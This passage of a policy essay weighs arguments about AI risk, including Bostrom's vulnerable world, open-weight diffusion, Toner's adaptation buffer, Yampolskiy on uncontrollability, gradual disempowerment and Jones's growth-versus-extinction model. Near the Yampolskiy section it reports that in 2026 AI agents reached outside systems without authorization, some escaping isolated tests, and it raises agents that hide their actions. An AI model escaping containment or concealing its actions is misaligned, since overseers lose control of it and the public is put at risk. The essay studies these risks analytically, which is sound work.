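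The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* (2026) is about how predictions shape the future, distrusts warnings from technology executives. *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) discusses the prediction that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. Véliz advises people to ask who is making such a prediction, what data it comes from and who gains if others believe it. In her view, most predictions contain "veiled orders". An executive who calls his product the most important in history wants people to buy it, and one who calls it terrifying may want more power in exchange for a promise to control it.

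Her questions are good, and they apply equally to Altman's forecast of abundance. But a speaker's motives do not determine whether a prediction is true. For example, the belief that smoking causes cancer is true, even though companies that sell nicotine gum profit from it.

Véliz also writes that predictions fulfill themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. She is right, but some predictions come true whether or not anyone believes them. If nobody buys glasses that record everything their wearers see, the prediction that everyone will wear them fails. But an engineered virus would infect people who had never heard a prediction about it. Human choices would still affect whether anyone could make the virus, so the future would remain open, as she insists, but refusing to believe in the virus would not help.

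### Investment lost to fear

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He thinks warnings about AI drive away the money that would make it safer. TechSpot reported that he called the "doomer narrative" unhelpful to society on the podcast No Priors. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider article, quotes him as saying that when 90% of the messaging is about pessimism and the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer".

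Some spending makes AI both more useful and safer. No hospital wants an AI system that invents drug doses, so a developer who hopes to sell to hospitals has to pay to fix that fault. If investors are frightened away, the developer might leave the fault unfixed.

But total investment shows little sign of such fear. NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* reports that Huang himself, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos later that January, called 2025 the largest year ever for venture capital, with over $100 billion invested, mostly in young AI companies. Investment might have been even higher without the warnings, so this does not refute him. But he would also need to show that the lost investment would have paid for safety and not just for more capable models. Fear could even increase spending on safety, because a company that worries about a disaster has more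 reason to test its products.

By May, Huang was making a similar argument about workers. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, quotes him as saying that it would be harmful to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the United States then needed more of them than ever. Ma cites data from Indeed, a hiring site, showing rising demand for software engineers. The data support Huang's view that the predictions of job losses are wrong, but they do not show that the predictions discouraged anyone from becoming an engineer. Even a real shortage would be evidence about forecasts of unemployment, not about warnings of extinction. Whether the shortage made AI more dangerous would depend on what the missing engineers would have worked on.

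Huang would profit from the investment he recommends. As with the executives Véliz criticizes, this is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make him wrong.

### Precaution that prevents learning

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the more general argument that resilience is usually a better strategy for dealing with danger than anticipation. Anticipation means predicting harms and preventing them. Resilience is the capacity to absorb harms, recover from them, and learn from them. Banning a risky drug is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases provides resilience.

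*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, explains his reasoning. Wildavsky starts from the fact that nobody can be certain what a new technology will do. He adds that the same things often cause both safety and harm, so preventing the harm can also prevent the safety. His third principle is that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks. For example, if one hospital tries an AI scheduling system and it fails, other hospitals can learn from the failure with little harm to themselves. If a regulator forbids all of them to try, they learn nothing, and they may all make the same mistake together once the ban ends. Wildavsky called this kind of regulation "trial without error".

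He also proposed a minimum standard for safety rules. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarizes it, a rule must save more people than it kills. A rule can kill people by delaying a treatment or by using up money they would have spent on better food and medical care. The institute campaigns against regulation and says that many expensive American rules fail the standard. But the standard is close to the net-effect test and does not favor either side in advance.

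Wildavsky allowed exceptions, preferring anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

These exceptions support anticipation more clearly for some AI risks than for others. An engineered pandemic is fairly well understood, and some precautions are known, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, so Wildavsky's criteria could support anticipation. A takeover by misaligned AI might also be impossible to recover from, but researchers disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it. If recovery is impossible, trial and error would be reckless, but a precaution chosen in ignorance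 might be useless. As a compromise, developers could follow Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown "in small doses" by testing a new system on limited tasks before giving it wider powers. This works only if the early tests resemble what the system will do later.

Short also disputed Wildavsky's argument that, because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered. And governments helped improve public health partly by monitoring it, so the safety record, like the fall in disaster deaths, is partly due to anticipation. Short also thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to fairness, since the people who suffer from an experiment may not be the ones who gain from it.

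### Controls that concentrate power or weaken defenses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, worries about who would hold the power to enforce precautions. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he opposes strict licensing of AI models and surveillance of their development. He expects such controls to be ineffective or to backfire by concentrating power, and fears they could reverse some of the social progress of the Enlightenment.

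Suppose only five licensed companies may run the most powerful models. Their managers, and any officials who can give them orders, would have a tool nobody else had. The more dangerous the tool, the more power it would give them over everyone else, and the more reason an ambitious politician would have to take control of the companies. This objection to precaution therefore gets stronger if AI turns out to be very dangerous, while most others get weaker. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make a related point in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, where they read the history of technology as evidence that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

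A supporter of licensing can answer that power is likely to concentrate anyway, because few organizations can afford to train the largest models, and that a license could at least impose duties on them. A mistaken licensing law is also easier to correct than a mistaken release, because a legislature can repeal the law but nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published. Howard could reply that the license holders might become strong enough to stop a legislature from repealing anything. He describes the problem as a balance between defending society and empowering society to defend itself. The right balance depends largely on how much damage one person with the tool could do, compared with a government that had it alone.

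*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the case against restriction. They argue that developers can't build a model that is impossible to misuse, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal passwords. They would put the main defenses where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

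Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI. With limited exceptions, they expect such policies to increase the long-run risks of AI. The policies depend on nobody leaking or stealing a model and on no adversary training its own. If they fail, a society that relied on them may have few other defenses. Restriction also leaves more products dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw can affect them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It also means that fewer outside researchers can examine the models for faults.

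They concede that promoting open models and competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists. They still recommend these policies for now because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but they want governments to be ready to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their reasoning about the future, arguing that AI could change society gradually at first and still be unlike any earlier technology. But it accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is exceptional and adversaries are speeding up.

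In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and its core techniques are well known. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They consider encryption a closer precedent. The United States government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, but court rulings and policy changes later eased the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

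Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for weak defenses works against part of their case, though. If controls on AI are harmful because they draw attention away from resilience, one would expect governments to invest more in resilience without them. But Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of investment on the federal government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and coordinating its agencies, which dropping the controls would not fix. Weak controls could still be worth having if the government is unlikely to build anything better in the meantime.

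### A restricted model, worked through

Suppose a new AI model can find 1,000 serious security flaws in software. A rule reserves it for approved users for four months, after which everyone has access to it or an equivalent. Once the software's maintainers have the model, they can together fix 100 flaws a month.

One way to measure the danger is to count flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw open to attack for one month. Without the rule, attackers and maintainers get the model on the same day. The number of open flaws falls steadily from 1,000 to zero over ten months, which adds up to 5,000 flaw-months. If the rule gives every maintainer early access, they fix 400 flaws before the attackers start. The remaining 600 take another six months to fix, which adds up to 1,800 flaw-months.

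But approval may not reach everyone who needs it. Suppose it covers only half the maintainers, who are responsible for half the flaws and half the repairs, and the rest can't start until month four. Suppose also that some attackers, perhaps a foreign intelligence service, had their own equivalent from the beginning. The rule then slows down the maintainers without approval but not those attackers.

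| Policy | Flaw-months open to attackers whom the rule delays | Flaw-months open to attackers with their own equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Four-month rule, all maintainers approved | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| Four-month rule, half approved | 3,400 | 7,000 |

With full approval, the rule reduces exposure to the attackers it delays and does not increase exposure to the others. With half approved, it reduces exposure to the delayed attackers by 1,600 flaw-months but increases exposure to the others by 2,000. If both groups do equal damage per flaw-month, the rule then makes things worse. It helps if the delayed attackers do more than 1.25 times as much damage per flaw-month as the others, for example because there are thousands of delayed attackers and the intelligence service mostly spies.

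These numbers are invented, but a real case would depend on who already has an equivalent, which maintainers the rule leaves out, how fast the others can make repairs and how long the restriction can last. If approved users waste the four months, the rule only postpones the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restriction might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and a hurried approval process could easily leave them out.

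Delaying every new model by a few months would also help more than it sounds, because defenders would get a head start each time. The delay would help much less with a model that helps to design viruses, because programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than four months.

### Three different targets

People who say that fighting the risks of AI makes them worse may be objecting to talk about the risks, to the belief that doom is certain, or to particular controls. Huang objects to the talk but, in Ma's account, supports guard rails. Amodei criticizes the belief that doom is certain, but he discusses the risks at length and asks for rules. Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor object to certain controls.

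An argument against one of these need not apply to the others. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks and to require reports of harmful incidents, neither of which is likely if people stop discussing the risks. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument against controls doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Someone can also support strict controls without believing that a catastrophe is likely. An insurer might put the chance of one at 1% and still refuse to cover a company that doesn't test its models.

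A critic might answer that each of the three leads to the next, because talk persuades people that doom is coming and frightened people then demand bad controls. This could happen, but the critic would have to show that the warnings led to those particular controls, and that the controls added more danger than other responses to the same warnings removed. A warning about software flaws could lead a government to restrict access to the model that finds them, or to pay hospitals to repair their systems. An argument against restricting the model would then be a reason to pay for repairs, and the hospitals would still need the warning.

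## The case that some harms cannot be prevented outright

Critics and supporters of AI controls often agree that no safeguard will stop every attempt to do harm. People give several arguments for this and tend to treat them as one. The first is that if enough people try something, somebody will probably succeed. The second is that science may produce an invention so destructive that ordinary policing can't cope with it. The third is that dangerous capabilities might spread from a few companies to everyone, and the fourth is that it might be impossible to fully control an AI system more capable than its makers. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and each argument supports different precautions.

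### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to cause some harm succeeds with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If there are n independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a thousand attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. (The same formula gives the 55% chance in the earlier example of 8,000 would-be mass killers.) Safeguards that cut each attempt's chance of success tenfold, to 0.01%, reduce the 63% to about 10%. But if cheap AI also multiplies the number of attempts by a hundred, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.995%.

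When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n times p, the average number of successes to expect. That number is 1 in the first case, 0.1 in the second and 10 in the third. Safeguards therefore have to improve as fast as attempts multiply just to keep the danger from growing. To hold the chance of any success to 1% against 100,000 attempts, defenders would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about one in ten million.

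The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a very unwise act becomes likely when enough people can each do it alone, even if they all mean well. Suppose that 100 laboratories discover a method that makes viruses spread more easily, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is over 99%, compared with 23% if there were only five laboratories.

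The formula works only if the attempts are independent and the odds stay the same. But attackers often face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a recipe for a pathogen works, and that if it does, each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts now give about a 10% chance of success instead of 63%. A million attempts would hardly raise that chance, because there is a 90% chance that the recipe doesn't work.

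Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. Suppose the first attacker has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure lets defenders cut the next attacker's chance by 1% of its current value. The chance that anyone ever succeeds would then stay below 10%, however many people tried. Eventual success is therefore certain only if the odds don't fall fast enough, and the same is true of a danger that recurs every year.

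The calculation also leaves out how much damage a successful attack does. If a company receives a thousand fraudulent emails, at least one will probably fool somebody, but the company will probably survive. The calculation is relevant to humanity's survival only if one success, or as many as attackers could realistically achieve, would cause a catastrophe.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom asks whether technology could become that destructive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

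Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed physics departments, but other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and nobody could have collected all the glass. He thinks that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

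Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

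He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy, and a few people want it | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage, and it adds up | A much more severe form of global warming |
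| 0 | People go ahead in good faith with a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could fit more than one row. A model that let anyone design a deadly virus would be Type 1. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone less careful. Hidden dangers are harder to illustrate, but experts have made the kind of mistake that could let one go unnoticed. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, because a form of lithium they had left out of their calculations also fed the reaction.

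Bostrom considers four remedies. He rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, but supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help against Type 2a, where persuading a few governments might be enough, but would do little against Type 1. He guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 100,000, halving the attackers makes a difference only about 6% of the time, when the full number would have been enough but half of it isn't.

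The remaining remedies are policing that intercepts almost every plot, and global governance strong enough to make states comply. As a possible example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output.

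A government with this system could also use it to crush all opposition. Bostrom acknowledges that even building the system and leaving it switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, whereas survivors might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, which is enough to meet his definition of devastation. Someone could therefore accept his hypothesis and still think the surveillance system is worse than the disasters it is meant to prevent. Repeated attempts are a problem for surveillance too, since a system that lasted for centuries would give every future ruler a chance to abuse it.

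Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He adds that a system people plan calmly may be safer than one they build in a panic, and that waiting for clear evidence of a vulnerability could leave only days to respond. These are reasons to think about such powers early, but they don't show that anyone could keep them under control for long. He claims only that the hypothesis is one reason for surveillance and global governance, and leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them. In the meantime, he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that individuals don't need their own machines.

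### How quickly capabilities spread

Companies usually offer their most capable models only through their own services, where they can watch for misuse and cut off customers who misuse them. These controls stop working once an open-weight model can do the same things, because users can remove its safeguards and run it in private. The time until such a model is released determines how long everyone else has to prepare.

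*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the delay for hacking skills. It compares open models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 20-hour attack, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The network results are weaker evidence, because they come from fewer tests and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

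Copying a capability also tends to make it cheaper. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a delay of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. For capabilities in general, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months from January 2026, compared with about three in its estimate of October 2025. The gap in its capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimates come from different tests and periods, so they don't show whether the delay is getting longer or shorter, but all the figures for 2026 are between four and seven months.

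These figures describe how long open models took to match past achievements, and a large advance might take longer to copy. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so we can't use them to predict when an open model could help someone make a virus.

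Controls on computing power can't solve the problem of AI misuse for long, as Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Training the best model in the world takes more computing power each year, so a government can at least find the few companies that do it. But the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb required less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

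Training costs support her point. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

### Using the delay to prepare

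Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Companies could train power grid operators to deal with AI-assisted attacks. Governments could prepare for biological attacks by stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and paying for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Toner isn't an expert on either kind of attack and offers these only as examples. She would lengthen the buffer by holding back dangerous capabilities for a limited time and by forecasting them earlier, but opposes trying to hold them back indefinitely.

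Bernardi and colleagues sort the preparations by the stage at which they work. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and get into a company's computers. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training employees and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones.

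These measures reduce the risk from repeated attempts in different ways. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If society halves the number of attempts, halves each attempt's chance of success and contains half of the attacks that succeed, the expected number of disasters falls from 1 to one eighth. The chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to about 12%. No single measure has to be very effective, though the gain is smaller if the measures tend to fail together.

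Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions on AI models, and recommend releasing new models in stages to gain time. Unlike restrictions, adaptation doesn't risk blocking good uses such as vaccine research, but it can be slow. They note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

AI might leave much less time than that. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, but human decisions would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through the last hundred years of inventions while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. One of their examples of a slow institution is the US drug regulator, which met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly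 because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If faster research shortened a five-month delay tenfold, the total time to prepare would be about as long as that notice period.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, raises a similar worry that AI could help people build new weapons faster than protections against them. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape control. She writes that societies have long experience with criminals who get better tools but none with machines more capable than people.

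### Whether anyone can control advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people could not control machines more intelligent than themselves. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that a completely accurate explanation of a very advanced AI system would be too complicated for anyone to understand, and that an explanation simple enough to understand would leave something out. He also argues that nobody could predict all the decisions of a more intelligent system, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. If people can't fully understand a system or predict all its decisions, they can't check in advance that it will always be safe.

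Yampolskiy's argument about control starts with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a highway. A car that interprets the order might wait for a safe place, and one that knows the passenger's needs better might drive on to a restroom or ignore the order. As the car's judgment improves, the passenger gets better results but has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete control and complete safety.

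He also draws on mathematical limits. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, implies that no general procedure can always decide correctly whether a computer program will behave in some specified way. No test for safe AI can therefore give the right answer about every possible program.

But a result about all possible programs doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop running, yet a program that counts to ten and then quits will clearly stop. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Developers choose which AI systems to build, so in principle they could build only systems they can check. Yampolskiy's point about prediction has a similar gap. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can safely predict who will win. Someone might likewise be sure that an AI system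 will stay within its budget without knowing what it will buy.

This reply shows that safe advanced systems may be possible, but not that anyone knows how to build them. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, which its developers wrote with a proof in mind. A language model gets its behavior from training, and nobody has a precise definition of "safe" to check it against. Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof should be on AI developers, which seems reasonable for a system that could kill everyone. His standard of complete control is stricter than necessary for most other systems, because people manage many dangerous machines that sometimes fail.

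In interviews he has compared a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it must never fail, however long it runs. This comparison applies the argument from repeated attempts to the AI system's own decisions, and it depends on the same assumption, that failures don't become rare fast enough to keep the total risk low.

Containment has already failed for more ordinary reasons. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories reached outside computer systems without authorization, in some cases during tests that were supposed to keep them isolated. The incidents show that developers relied on barriers with mistakes or gaps, and that agents far from superintelligent could get through without anyone intending it, though they don't prove that containment is impossible. Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough runs. If an agent escapes in one run in ten million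 and a laboratory carries out a million runs a month, it should expect an escape about every ten months. People discovered the 2026 intrusions and could respond, but they might not have that chance with an agent better at hiding its actions.

### Harm that comes from useful AI

Humanity might also lose control without an attack or an escape. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through AI that does its job well. In their view, companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These people can withhold their help by striking, refusing orders or leaving. If AI does the same work at lower cost, each organization gains by replacing people, and any that holds back may lose to its competitors. Over time, people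 lose much of their power to make institutions respond to them.

Taxes are a good example. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions together raise about half of all tax revenue, so a government loses money when its citizens lose their jobs. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, the government would have more reason to please those companies than to educate its citizens. The companies could then use their wealth to influence laws, which might make human workers and voters matter even less. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if nobody had wanted it.

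Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar process in which AI systems replace board members, policymakers and military commanders because they seem more efficient. The systems' work then becomes too complicated for people to check, so organizations use other AI systems to audit it. Requiring human approval for important decisions would help, but only as long as the person approving them understands them and can realistically say no.

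This harm is difficult to prevent because almost every step toward it benefits somebody. It most resembles Bostrom's Type 2b, in which many small, profitable acts add up to a disaster. He suspects that a gain of less than 1% of yearly income could tempt half the world's population into such an act, and a company could save far more than that by replacing an office full of people with AI. The process could also make a deliberate takeover easier. 80,000 Hours argues that AI systems could more easily gather the resources to disempower people if they already held crucial positions in the economy.

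Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well formal rights protect people. Retired people do little paid work, but many democracies treat them well because they vote. Citizens could also tax AI companies or own shares in them, especially if they acted while governments still needed their work. But retired people live among working relatives who share their interests, and no country has tested whether voting alone would protect a whole population that had nothing else to bargain with. Employment figures so far show that AI has displaced few workers, so their argument remains a forecast about much more capable AI.

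### Stop, slow or adapt

Researchers who agree that some harm will happen despite efforts to prevent it still disagree about whether to stop the development of advanced AI, slow it down or adapt to it. People who want to stop tend to think that the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. Yampolskiy wants developers to build specialized tools, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and not to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt for much the same reason. They see little value in extra time for vaccines and software repairs if no preparation would work against a superintelligent system.

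A halt would initially be easier to enforce than a ban on capabilities that have already spread. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit who builds the huge computing centers that train the most capable models, but she considers them useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. As training gets cheaper, people could build the forbidden systems on smaller computers, and governments would have to tighten the halt or abandon it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect any serious restriction to grow this way. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that governments would end up deciding which models and research anyone may publish, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could still undo the restriction. They ask its supporters to specify in advance where they would stop.

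Slowing down makes more sense to people who think defenses can be built but take time, because a delay then gives defenders a head start, as it did for the software maintainers in the earlier example.

Some of the disagreement arises because people don't state which harm they have in mind. When Toner questions people who argue for keeping AI out of terrorists' hands, many turn out to be at least as worried about a takeover by AI. They also expect such rapid progress that restrictions would matter only for a short time. Their practical proposals, such as delaying open releases by a year or two, are close to her own position.

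People also disagree about which risks they would accept in order to reduce others. Anyone who fears a homemade plague more than a police state has a reason to accept surveillance that others would consider the greater danger. Adaptation involves a similar choice. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using AI to defend against AI, and a hospital may need software that reacts to an intrusion faster than any employee could. But institutions that protect themselves by handing more decisions to machines also move closer to the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

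## How much risk economic growth can justify

Whether to stop, slow down or adapt depends partly on how much the benefits of AI are worth. People who expect AI to make everyone several times richer might accept a risk of extinction that they would never accept for slightly better chatbots. Economists have built models to estimate how much risk is justified. Nobody knows the most important inputs, so the models can't produce a reliable number, but they show which assumptions favor caution and which favor taking the risk.

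### How long to run a dangerous AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built one of the simplest models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which appeared in a journal the next year as *The AI Dilemma*. He imagines an AI system that makes the economy grow very fast but could kill everyone, and asks how many years people should run it. After T years, the value of the goods and services that each person consumes in a year is

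c = c0 × e^(gT)

where c0 is consumption today, g is the yearly growth rate and e is about 2.718, the constant used for continuous compounding. The chance that humanity has survived is

S = e^(−δT)

where δ is the hazard rate. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, ten years of AI multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival. To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c every year forever.

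To compare the growth with the risk, we need the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which Jones calls v. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. Formally, v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the well-being (or utility) a person gets from a year of consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption.

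Suppose people run the system for one more year. Everyone's consumption then rises by a fraction g in every later year, but there is a probability δ that everyone loses those later years, each worth v times a year's consumption. For each later year, the expected gain is g and the expected loss is δ × v. The number of people and the number of later years multiply both sides equally, so they cancel out. Running the system longer pays as long as δ × v is less than g, and people should stop when

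v = g / δ

As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and v rises, so even a very productive AI eventually stops being worth the risk. At today's v of 6, an AI that brought 10% growth would be worth starting only if the hazard rate were below about 1.7% a year. If it brought 1% growth, the limit would be about 0.17%.

How soon people should stop depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant. If it is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. Jones calculated the best choice for 10% growth and a starting v of 6.

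| Risk aversion | Hazard rate per year | Best number of years | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

With logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard rate, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times the consumption. At 2%, g/δ is 5, already less than the value of a year of life, so the best choice is not to use AI at all. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up". Since the best choice depends so heavily on them, the table is not a sound basis for deciding whether to build AI.

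### Why unlimited wealth may be worth little

The first two rows differ because well-being has a ceiling in only one of them. If we set today's consumption at 1, Jones's formula for a risk aversion of 2 is u = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today, 6.9 at ten times today's consumption, and never reaches 7, however rich people become. A gain of less than one unit can't justify much risk of losing the six people already have. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds another 0.69 units without limit.

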